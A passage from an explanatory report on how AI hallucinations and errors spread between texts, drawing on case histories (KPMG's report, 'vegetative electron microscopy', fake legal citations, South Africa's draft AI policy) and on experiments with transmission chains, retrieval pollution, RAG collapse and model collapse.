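Wikipedia has no official set of correct answers to check articles against, and its volunteers mostly measure how an article was produced rather than how many of its statements are false. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran AI-text detectors on articles created in August 2024. The detectors, set to flag 1 percent of articles from before ChatGPT, flagged more than 5 percent of new English articles and smaller shares of new German, French and Italian ones. Flagged articles tended to be of lower quality, but knowing whether a person or a model wrote an article isn't enough to tell whether it is accurate.

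The problem appears to be much worse in small languages. Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia told Judah (2025), in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (*MIT Technology Review*), that they estimated 40 to 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine's own audit of the Inuktitut edition found that more than two-thirds of pages longer than a few sentences had machine-written portions. One article in the Greenlandic edition gave Canada's population as 41.

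These are rough estimates. Measuring the error rate exactly would require judges who read the language well and know the subjects. Small editions have few such people, which is also why bad translations stay up. Wikipedia supplies a large part of the text from which models learn these languages, so the next translation tool can learn and repeat the mistranslations.

Wikipedia has some indirect ways to tell whether a person has checked a machine's draft. Its translation tool calculates how much of the draft a translator has left unchanged, and it can block publication above a set limit. This detects a lack of effort, but a translator can rephrase a false sentence and still pass. Since August 2025, the English edition has also let administrators quickly delete articles with signs that nobody reviewed a model's draft, such as citations of works that do not exist or leftover remarks addressed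 to the user. These signs are reliable, but they identify only careless cases.

### Clinical notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that record a consultation, transcribe it and draft the note for the patient's file. An auditor can compare the note with the transcript, so the standard is clearer than for news, but a clinician has to judge whether a missing detail matters.

Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from model-written notes. The clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of the sentences and judged 44 percent of those to be major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also omitted 3.45 percent of the material in the transcripts, though a smaller share of the omissions was major. These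 averages cover 18 combinations of prompts and procedures, some much worse than others, so they do not describe any one product. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe.

Comparing a note with a transcript cannot reveal errors in the transcript. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and the researchers classed 38 percent of these as harmful, such as references to violence. Invented text was more common in transcripts of speakers with aphasia, who pause for longer. A checker needs the recording to find such an error, but some scribe companies delete recordings to protect privacy.

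An error in a note can easily reach later notes, because doctors often copy text forward from one visit to the next. Steinkamp and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed more than 100 million notes from one American health system and found that 50.1 percent of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The notes date from before AI scribes were common, so the study measures how much text is copied but not how many model errors have spread this way.

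### From error rates to numbers of errors

The clinical rate of 1.47 percent can't be compared directly with the 12 percent for election answers, because the first counts sentences and the second counts whole answers. At 1.47 percent, notes of 30 sentences would contain about 44 hallucinations per 100 notes on average. The unit also matters for Google's overviews. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11 percent of claims, but because an overview contains about 13 claims on average, 58 percent of the overviews they checked had at least one unsupported claim.

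The rates measured in audits also go out of date. Gemini 3 wrote the better of the two sets of overviews in Oumi's test, but it was Google's most capable model only until May 2026 (The Deep View, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026).

Commentators nevertheless multiply such rates by the number of users. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, combined Oumi's error rate of 9 percent with Google's five trillion searches a year and arrived at about 225 billion false or misleading summaries. But 9 percent of five trillion is 450 billion, so the lower figure seems to assume that an overview appears on half of all searches. In the sample that Xu and colleagues collected, one appeared on 13.7 percent. With that share, the product is about 62 billion:

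5 trillion × 0.137 × 0.09 ≈ 62 billion

Neither total is reliable. The 9 percent comes from questions that developers had selected because models had answered them wrongly. The 13.7 percent comes from trending searches, few of which are phrased as full questions. Searches phrased as questions produced an overview more often, 64.7 percent of the time in the same sample.

Even an accurate total would be only a rough guide to harm. It counts a wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum, one of the errors in Oumi's test, the same as a wrong ballot deadline. It includes summaries that nobody read and, as The Decoder points out, cases where the ordinary search results might have misled the user too. If a million people get the same false summary, the total rises by a million, although Google could fix them all with one correction. But the total counts an error only when Google displays it, so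 it leaves out the copies that readers then put into articles or reports.

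## Case histories of errors followed from text to text

To trace an error from text to text, an investigator finds it in one document and looks for the same claim in later ones. Publication dates show which text came first, and identical wording or an explicit credit shows that one writer used the other's text. It is harder to show that the error in the first document came from a model, because few writers publish their prompts and drafts. Most case histories therefore include some links that are documented and some that are inferred.

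### KPMG's report on agentic AI

KPMG, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service, in October 2025. The report promotes agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. One part consists of short case studies from 16 countries, with 45 endnotes.

GPTZero, the detection company that scanned the NeurIPS papers, checked these 45 endnotes one by one. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* (June 2026) lists only five that point accurately to a real source. Another 28 resemble a real source but have a reworded title or a wrong author or date, and 12 are too vague to match with anything. Most of the 40 faulty notes therefore lead, with some effort, to a real document, so the count does not mean that KPMG cited 40 works that do not exist.

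Whether those documents support KPMG's case studies is a separate matter. GPTZero judged this for the 33 notes that it could match:

| Endnote | Source supports the claim | Source partly supports it | Source does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Garbled (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

These grades are rough, since GPTZero marked one source down to partial support for its poor quality, which is a different fault from failing to support the claim. Still, an accurate endnote did not guarantee a sound claim. KPMG wrote that the Swiss bank UBS uses AI agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance. The endnote gives the correct title of a real magazine article, so a program that looks up titles would have accepted it, but GPTZero found that the article does not describe such agents.

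GPTZero sells the software it used, and its article ends by inviting readers to try it. The best evidence that the claims are false comes from the organisations they describe. The *Financial Times* checked GPTZero's findings and contacted four of the organisations, according to Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, a reprint of the newspaper's article. UBS called KPMG's claim "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways called the claim about its AI agents inaccurate, and Transport for London called another misleading. KPMG had also written that the health service in Greater Manchester uses AI agents to triage patients and predict readmissions. A spokesperson replied that this did not really match the press release it was based on, which was about a tool for lung cancer.

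These replies do not show that a model wrote the claims. GPTZero infers that one did from the mistakes in the endnotes, which repeatedly reword titles and name an article's subject as its author. Its AI-text detector also rated several case studies as probably AI-generated, but the detector is another GPTZero product. KPMG removed the report and announced a review, but neither confirmed nor denied in its published statement that a model was involved. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), an entry in a public collection of AI failures, lists the system and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) presents GPTZero's inference as fact.

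### Where KPMG's claims went next

According to GPTZero, three trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered the report. Borrowing is easy to document in two of the trade articles. CXM World's *KPMG’s Customer Experience Excellence Report Highlights Global CX Trends* reprints, word for word, a passage about Kraken, the software platform of the energy supplier Octopus Energy. The passage describes Kraken's AI agents as managing household appliances and interacting with electric cars and solar panels. GPTZero rates this claim as only partly supported because the cited source does not describe Kraken as working at the level of individual homes.

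CX Dive, another trade publication, repeated KPMG's figure that 55 percent of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. GPTZero finds the figure suspicious because KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month, put the share at 71 percent. GPTZero assumes the figure came from this survey, but says there may be a plausible explanation for the discrepancy. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* left out that caution and reported that KPMG contradicts its own data, which shows that a human journalist can present a suspicion as fact, just as a model can.

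Neither trade article repeats any of the four claims that the organisations rejected to the *Financial Times*. Copying is better documented for the doubtful statements than for the most clearly false ones. This difference matters when the case is cited as proof that hallucinations spread through the press.

GPTZero also published one conversation with ChatGPT and one with Gemini in which the model cited KPMG's report directly. These conversations show that the report had reached the models' answers, but not how often this happened. There is no sign that the errors reached the models through the trade press. Each known copy came directly from the report rather than from another copy, so deleting a trade article would not have stopped the chatbots from finding the original.

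The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* gives GPTZero chief executive Edward Tian's term for errors that people and AI systems pick up from trusted reports as "secondary hallucinations", while the *Financial Times* quotes him as saying "second-hand hallucinations". Tian may have used both, or one outlet may have changed the wording. Both terms describe how an error spreads rather than a new kind of error. The journalist at the trade site CXM World accurately copied the passage about Kraken from KPMG's report, so the copy was no more or less true than the original. But the claim now appeared in two sources, one dependent on the other, which could make it seem better supported.

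### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A model can also pass on an error that began elsewhere. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique, but no such technique exists. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, reconstructed how the phrase got into language models and into published papers:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
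| Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron" in the next | The scanned pages and the faulty text | Documented |
| Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used the phrase in English | The papers themselves | Documented |
| The Iranian papers did so because of a translation error | The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique | Inferred |
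| Language models learned the phrase | Several models completed passages with it | Documented |
| They learned it from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages | A comparison of what is known about different models' training data | Inferred |
| Authors of later papers got it from models | The phrase became more common in the 2020s | Inferred |

The researchers tested the models by having each one continue snippets of the original papers. GPT-3 consistently used the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one example with a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced the error.

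The researchers compared GPT-2 with GPT-3 to narrow down when the phrase entered the training data. That is reasonable, but GPT-3 is also much larger, so it may just be better at retaining rare phrases. Also, a model that completes a passage from an old paper has learned the phrase in that setting, but it might not use the phrase when asked to draft a description of a new experiment.

By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. No record links any of them to a particular model. Some authors may have made the same translation error independently, and others may have copied the phrase from an earlier paper. The rise in the 2020s fits the researchers' explanation, but with so few papers it is weak evidence on its own.

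The Iranian papers appeared before GPT-3 did, so the model did not invent the phrase. Kalai and colleagues' theorem predicts errors that arise even when the training text is free of mistakes, but GPT-3 made this one by reproducing its training text faithfully. Better training on the same data would not have removed the error and might have made the model more likely to repeat it. A user could not tell from the output whether the model had inherited an error or invented it, since both kinds can be equally fluent.

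Snoswell and colleagues could trace the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" because it is meaningless. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it except to discuss the mistake, so a simple search finds nearly every copy. But a search for "38 percent" finds millions of pages, almost all unrelated to the province's clinics. Some screening programs now flag "vegetative electron microscopy" in new papers, but they could do so only after someone had noticed it.

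### False cases in a judge's order

Courts keep dated records of what each side filed and what the judge decided, which should make errors easier to trace. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a register of court decisions about hallucinated material. One entry concerns *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, which the Supreme Court of the US state of Georgia decided on May 5, 2026.

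Charlotin lists two fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones, and lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. The Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back. The sanctions included a six-month suspension from appearing before the Supreme Court, presumably for the prosecutor.

The entry says that the problem involved the judge as well as the prosecutor, but not how the false cases moved between them. They most likely passed from the prosecutor's draft into the judge's order, because American trial judges often sign orders that one of the parties has prepared. If so, the judge may have adopted the error without using a model. It is also possible that both used one.

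Other entries in Charlotin's register concern the same kind of error by arbitrators and tribunals. In April 2026 a court in Québec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In India, a lawyer alleged that a tribunal had cited Supreme Court judgments that nobody could verify, and the Supreme Court ordered an affidavit listing them. The register still records the Indian case as an allegation.

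An error is more dangerous in a judge's decision than in a lawyer's filing. The opposing lawyer has a reason to challenge a filing, usually by a deadline. Once the judge signs an order, the parties must obey it unless another court changes it, and lawyers in later cases can cite it without looking at the filing behind it.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

Government documents also go through several offices before publication, and each has a chance to catch errors. Rest of World, a publication that covers technology outside the West, describes five cases in which false references got through. The most prominent is South Africa's draft national AI policy.

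The country's Cabinet approved the draft on March 25, 2026, according to the newsletter article *AI Hallucinations Have Moved From the Chatbot to the Cabinet Room*, and the communications department published it for comment on April 10. News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) then revealed that some of the journal articles cited in the draft did not exist. Rest of World reports that the civil rights group Article One counted at least six hallucinations among the 67 sources. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that at least 10 percent of the academic references were hallucinations. Six in 67 is 9 percent, so the figures agree if a few of the 67 sources are not academic. The government withdrew the draft on April 26.

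It is well documented that the references are false, but only inferred that a model wrote them. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, presented this as "the most plausible explanation". His explanation does not settle which tool produced them or whether they were already in the draft when the Cabinet approved it. Some retellings leave out this uncertainty. Rest of World writes that AI created the fake research, and The Next Web quotes the chair of the parliamentary committee advising the department to "skip using ChatGPT this time".

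Two of Rest of World's other cases have stronger evidence that a model was involved. The consulting firm Deloitte confirmed to the Australian government that generative AI had caused reference errors in a report the firm had sold to a ministry. *The Washington Post* found that some web links in an American government report on children's health contained a tag that many people regard as a trace of ChatGPT. Without an admission or a trace of this kind, an investigator has to infer a model's involvement from the style of the mistakes.

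The South African error passed through the drafting office and perhaps the Cabinet, but outside readers stopped it within about two weeks. The department had published the draft to invite comment, which gave journalists and campaigners a reason to read the bibliography. A briefing note that circulates only inside a ministry gets no such scrutiny, so its errors would rarely become case histories.

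### What a register of cases can show

Collections of cases help researchers find patterns that they could not see in a single history. Charlotin's register is the largest such collection for the law. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained an allegation. The programmer Willison (2025) points out in *AI Hallucination Cases* that these are cases in which somebody was caught.

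The register held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin listed 1,398 in early May 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that writes about legal AI, reports a total of 2,184 by October 10, including 1,492 from the United States.

These counts average about five new entries a day, both from December to May and from May to October. This steady rate does not show that the problem has stopped getting worse, because the same figures could arise if lawyers made more errors while judges grew tired of writing about them, or if Charlotin and the people who send in cases can process only about five a day. Decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they criticise. According to an analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and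 Society, a sample from the register is not comprehensive and went out of date almost immediately.

The register does not count all the filings that lawyers and litigants wrote with the help of a model, so nobody can use it to calculate an error rate. The American share of 68 percent depends partly on how many people there use these tools, how many decisions the courts publish and who searches for them, so it does not show that American lawyers are more careless. Lawyers also cannot use the register to choose the safest product, because a tool with many entries may be unreliable or merely popular.

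Tests can provide an error rate because the researchers decide how many questions to ask. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. Those rates don't measure how many of the errors lawyers would have removed before filing. The register covers errors that lawyers left in and a judge noticed.

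A register can still prove that a kind of error occurs in practice, set a minimum for how often, and show which safeguards failed. Some of Charlotin's entries name products made for lawyers, such as CoCounsel and Lexis+, so buying a specialised tool is not enough to prevent the problem. One clear case is enough to support a conclusion like this, even without a denominator.

### Why known cases are mostly easy ones

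The 50 most recent entries in Charlotin's register in early May 2026 give an idea of which errors courts notice. At least 42 involved something fabricated, usually a case that does not exist. Fifteen involved misrepresentation of a real case, but only one of these listed no other fault. In most of the other 14, the judge or the opposing lawyer may have first become suspicious because of the fabricated material.

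This does not mean that models rarely misrepresent real cases, because a misrepresentation, like any miscitation, takes longer to detect than a fabrication. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that people write 100,000 filings with a model, that 1 percent of these cite a fabricated case, and that 5 percent misrepresent a real one. If courts notice and write about 40 percent of the fabrications but only 1 percent of the misrepresentations, then:

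- fabrications: 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 400 entries
- misrepresentations: 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 50 entries

The register would contain eight fabrications for each misrepresentation, although misrepresentations were five times as common. Someone who used the register to decide what to check would concentrate on the rarer error. The clinic report's 38 percent would be even harder to notice, because there is no case to look up and no named organisation that could deny it.

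Collections that cover more than the law have a similar bias. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded the causes of 499 incidents from two public databases. They attributed 56 to hallucination and 198 to malicious use, much of it involving deepfakes. An incident could have more than one cause. The 56 are about 11 percent of the reported incidents, but hallucination's share of the harm that generative AI does may be different.

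Li and colleagues write that sensational events such as deepfakes probably get too much coverage, while employees who use AI without permission have a reason to hide it. Both databases also define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harm that builds up slowly. A false statistic that spreads through a hundred reports over three years has no obvious incident date. The researchers coded only 10 of the 499 incidents as pollution of the information ecosystem, the category closest to this kind of spread.

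Several reports of an incident may also come from a single investigation. The AI Incident Database lists three for the KPMG case. One is GPTZero's article, and another cites the *Financial Times*, whose reporting started from GPTZero's findings. The database created its entry on June 30, 2026, eight months after KPMG published its report. The case would not have appeared in any count of incidents before GPTZero examined the report's endnotes.

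Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of cases in the press, *AI in journalism*, for the trade publication Press Gazette and asks readers to send in missing ones. In one case, *The New York Times* attributed a quotation to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI-generated summary of his views. The list also includes writers who broke a publisher's rules on AI, whether or not their articles contained anything false, so its length is not a count of model errors.

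Some of Tobitt's cases came to light for reasons unrelated to the text. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column under the name of an author who did not exist, and its editors became suspicious only when the name on the invoice did not match the author's. *Wired* had caught another supposed freelancer the same way. A staff writer on the payroll could have submitted the same column without giving the editors that clue.

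## Experiments in which models reuse model-written text

Case histories cover errors that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how many copies a typical error leaves. A simple branching model, with invented numbers, shows what that total depends on. Suppose that each text with a certain error leads, on average, to 0.8 later texts that repeat it. Those lead to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. Counting the original, the average number of texts is

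1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If checks stop a quarter of the reuse, the average drops from 0.8 to 0.6 and the total from 5 texts to 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. A check that misses three copies in four therefore halves the number of texts with the error. Small changes in the average matter more as it approaches one, since the total is 10 texts at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. At one or more, the total has no fixed limit, and the spread slows only if the average falls, for example because writers lose interest in the subject.

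These totals are averages over many errors. If copying happens at random, with an average of 0.8 copies, about 45 percent of errors are never repeated (e^−0.8 ≈ 0.45), while a few reach dozens of texts.

The average of 0.8 could come from four later writers receiving the text, each with a one-in-five chance of repeating the error. Researchers usually study one of these two numbers at a time. In chains and simulated communities, they hand each text to the next writer themselves, so they learn how often an error survives rewriting. In retrieval experiments, they learn which texts a search passes on. Neither kind of experiment gives the average for real errors on the web. The KPMG case doesn't either, since every known copy came directly from the original report.

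### How details change along a chain

In a transmission chain, each participant rewrites the previous participant's version, as in the children's game of telephone. People distort messages in such chains without bad intent. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) compared abstracts of medical papers that crowd workers shortened in several steps with abstracts they shortened to the same length in one step. Errors built up over the steps, and the abstracts' conclusions were distorted most. But when the intermediate summaries were good, the final version was less distorted than a one-step summary.

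In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each new English version into single claims and checked them against the original. The texts lost little accuracy when translated through French, German or Dutch, and lost the most through Thai. One news story began with a lorry driver who was fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the story said that a bus had been fined $50,000. After 50, it said that the bus had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had struck it.

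Accuracy depended heavily on the settings, including temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy fell in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at 1.0 it kept falling. A stricter prompt also helped. But when each round took the text through four other languages, with the work split between two models, only about 5 percent of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds. The models in these experiments were much smaller than the leading ones, so the rates are a poor guide to how fast a current model would distort a text.

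*Lost Before Translation* used a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a task closer to everyday use. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article about library renovations that contained 26 details, such as names, dates and percentages. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps, telling the model at each step to share the important parts with the next one. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, and the final texts had about 50 words.

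The city's name survived in every chain, and the project's cost, $4.7 million, survived in most. Fewer than a quarter of the percentages, quotations and hedges survived, and half of the hedges disappeared in a single step. The models mostly deleted details rather than replacing them, unlike the models that turned a lorry into a bus. The prompt probably caused part of the loss, because it asked only for the important parts.

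Deleting details removes errors as well as true statements. A chain like this would probably drop the figure of 38 percent of clinics within a few steps, unless the models treated it as the main point of the story, as they apparently did with the $4.7 million. The loss of hedges is more worrying, because a guess can then be passed on as a plain statement.

In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started chains from ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. Cautious texts became firmer and overconfident texts milder, so a reader of the final text could no longer tell from its tone how strong the evidence had been. People who read relayed texts rated them as more credible than the originals but recalled fewer facts from them.

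### When published articles return to the writers

Outside such chains, writers often have several sources that disagree. Yi Liu tested models in this situation in *When Generated Information Returns* (October 2026). Liu took 12 facts, ten from fact-checking datasets and two about NASA events, and paired each with a false version that differed in one detail. One fact was that NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in September 2015, and the false version moved it to Houston.

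Four models took part: Kimi K2.6 and the Flash versions of Qwen3.8, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1. For each fact, each model ran a small community in which two writers produced one article each per round, for five rounds. Every writer received 12 items and an instruction to turn them into a short article for general readers. Six items gave the false version, two gave the true one and two supplied context. From the third round on, the community split into two branches that differed only in the remaining two items:

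- In the recirculation branch, these were the two articles that the branch had produced in the previous round.
- In the comparison branch, these were outside accounts with a matching word limit, three-quarters of them false.

Any difference between the branches should therefore come from the return of the articles, since writers in both had the same amount of material. The experiment produced 768 articles, 96 of them in the final round of each branch. Another model then marked what each article did with the false claim:

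| Final-round articles, out of 96 | Outside material | Returned articles |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorse it | 22 | 14 |
| Explicitly reject it | 15 | 18 |
| Adopt the correct version | 25 | 22 |

When articles were recirculated, more of the final texts contained the false claim but fewer presented it as true, because the models often reported the conflicting claims. One article stated that "Most community posts place the event in Houston" and added that others placed it in Washington. This was an accurate description of the posts, but the next writer could still repeat the error from it. An article that placed the briefing in Washington without mentioning Houston would have passed on nothing false. In the final round, all eight recirculation articles about the briefing mentioned Houston without rejecting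 or endorsing it. In the comparison branch, six did the same and two endorsed it.

A fact-checker who assesses only what an article itself asserts would therefore rate the recirculation branch as more accurate, although it contains more copies of the error. The clinic figure could survive in the same way, because once the newspaper has printed it, the sentence "some reports put the share at 38 percent" is true.

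The evidence is stronger for the rise in false claims than for the fall in endorsement. The 95 percent interval for the rise is 2 to 14 percentage points, but Kimi accounts for six of the seven additional articles with a false claim, so the rise may depend largely on one model. The interval for endorsement runs from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 6, so the drop from 22 to 14 could be due to chance. Endorsement was also lower over the last three rounds together, at 41 of 288 articles compared with 66, but those rounds come from the same 12 facts. Results also differed between facts. For example, a false quotation attributed to the German politician Heiko Maas became less common among unrejected claims when articles returned.

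The design limits how far the result applies to the web. Three-quarters of the outside accounts were false, so even in the comparison branch 89 percent of the final articles contained the error, which left little room for an increase. An error that appears in one source out of a hundred may behave differently. The errors were also planted, so the experiment covers only what happens after an error enters circulation. GLM marked all the articles and Qwen re-marked the final round, although both had written some of them. Qwen found fewer false claims but the same pattern, with false claims rising from 79 to 84 and endorsements falling from 19 to 9. Yi Liu checked the marking rules and samples of the results by hand.

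Neither this experiment nor the chains tested whether a later model drops the caution with which an earlier one reported an error. Yi Liu's writers kept receiving both versions, which gave them a reason to stay cautious. A writer that sees only the cautious article, and not the dispute behind it, is more like a model in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, where hedges disappeared quickly.

### When search results fill with model-written pages

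In those experiments the researchers chose what each writer read, but on the web a search engine often does. According to *When Generated Information Returns*, Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that model-written answers can displace human text in search rankings. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim, who all work for the search company Naver, measured the extent of this displacement as the number of model-written pages grows.

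The researchers took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten pages for each from Google. GPT-5 nano, in the role of a search-marketing specialist, wrote 20 more pages per question by combining random selections of those ten. The researchers added these synthetic pages one at a time, until 20 of the 30 pages for each question (67 percent) were synthetic. At each stage, a ranker picked the ten best pages and GPT-5 nano answered the question from them. One ranker was BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by their keywords, and the other was GPT-5 nano itself.

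| Synthetic share of the pool | Synthetic share of top ten, BM25 | Synthetic share of top ten, GPT-5 nano | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

At the last stage, a ranker that ignored all differences between the pages would have filled about 67 percent of the top ten with synthetic pages. Both rankers reached about 80 percent, although all ten original pages were still available. The share of correct answers barely changed.

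One reason is that the synthetic pages were correct more often. GPT-5 mini, the judge, rated 66.8 percent of them correct, compared with 51.7 percent of the originals, presumably because a page that combines several sources is more likely to include the right answer. The experiment therefore doesn't provide evidence that model-written pages make answers worse in general. When a model deliberately put false details into the added pages, those pages made up 19 percent of BM25's top ten at the last stage and almost none of GPT-5 nano's.

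The main loss was the independence of the sources. Every synthetic page derived from the same ten originals, so a top ten with eight synthetic pages may rest on far fewer than ten independent sources. In an invented example, each synthetic page draws on three of the ten originals, and one original gives a figure of 38 percent for the province's clinics. About six of the 20 synthetic pages (20 × 3/10) would draw on that original. If they all repeat the figure, a search can return seven pages that give 38 percent, though the figure comes from only one source. A test of average accuracy would miss this, because true figures are repeated in the same way.

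### Answers that settle on one version

Yu and colleagues' experiment covered only one generation of reuse, since no synthetic page drew on another. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested repeated rounds of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They gave a model a question and a set of pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited when answering that question, and collected ten answers. The model then expanded one answer into an online article, which the researchers put among the pages for the next round. In one version, each new article replaced an original page. In the most realistic version, new articles joined a growing pool and competed with the originals in a search.

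The researchers ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many questions asked for a comparison, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" The researchers counted the answers to these as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same people or products. For other questions, another model had to judge every pair of answers in a sample to be paraphrases. By these definitions, 79.6 percent of the simulations ended in collapse. In the largest group, 742 comparison questions with a search, the share of collapsed questions rose from 7 percent in the first round to 74 percent in the last. When the researchers added no articles, the answers did not collapse.

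A single article sometimes caused most of the increase in collapse. In the version with replacement, GPT-5.2 collapsed on 3 percent of comparison questions at the start, 23 percent after one article replaced one page, and 29 percent when all the pages were replaced at once.

The models cited 39 percent of their own articles, compared with 9 percent of other pages that a detector classed as AI-generated and 7 percent of human-written pages. Quality explained part of the difference, because the articles answered the question directly. But among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models cited 38 percent of their own and 13 percent of the original pages. Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own writing, but they could not tell whether style or content causes the preference.

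The study measured lost variety, not false statements. Questions about the best streamers have no single right answer, and Druck and Smith left out factual questions because their answers should agree anyway. At first, half of the answers mentioned the streamer xQc, and after five rounds all of them did. Another streamer, Ninja, was mentioned often at first but disappeared. When the researchers repeated the simulation, different names survived. Names that appeared in few of the first answers usually dropped out.

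If errors behave in the same way, a false statement that appears in one in ten answers will usually disappear but occasionally spread to every answer. A user who then asked again would get the same false statement each time, and might take the consistency as confirmation.

The simulations probably exaggerate the speed of the process, because no new human-written pages were added, each article addressed the exact question, and the model was instructed not to change the answer when it wrote the article. But ChatGPT already cites many model-written pages. With the help of GPTZero's detector, Druck and Smith classed 38.9 percent of the pages it cited for their questions in January 2026 as wholly or partly AI-generated, and 42.7 percent in June. They could not tell how many of those pages came from the same model. Both work at Graphite, which has a tool for tracking AI prompts and therefore a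 commercial interest in the subject.

### Feedback through training

Training models on model-written text risks model collapse, which became widely known through a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a language model on human text, a second model on the first one's output, and so on. The later models lost rare content first, and their output gradually resembled the original data less.

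*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an earlier version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper reports a milder result than model collapse's reputation suggests. The language models' error on human text rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. Shumailov and colleagues called this collapse because later models also wrote text that the first would never have produced. The later models were worse than the first but not useless.

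Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that such experiments throw away the earlier data in each generation, while developers tend to add to what they have. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error on unseen stories rose from one generation to the next. When they kept the original stories and added each model's output to them, the error stayed level or fell. Image generators still got worse when the earlier data was kept, but much more slowly than when it was replaced. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed original collection more than the value of human writing.

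Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate, the batch from generation i is only one part in i of the whole, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. A larger quantity of data is not enough by itself. If developers discard the original data but make the synthetic set larger each time, the contributions shrink only as 1/i, and their sum keeps growing slowly. In multiples of the first model's error, the sums are:

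| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Keeping all the data caps the error but doesn't remove it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model can still be worse than one trained only on real data.

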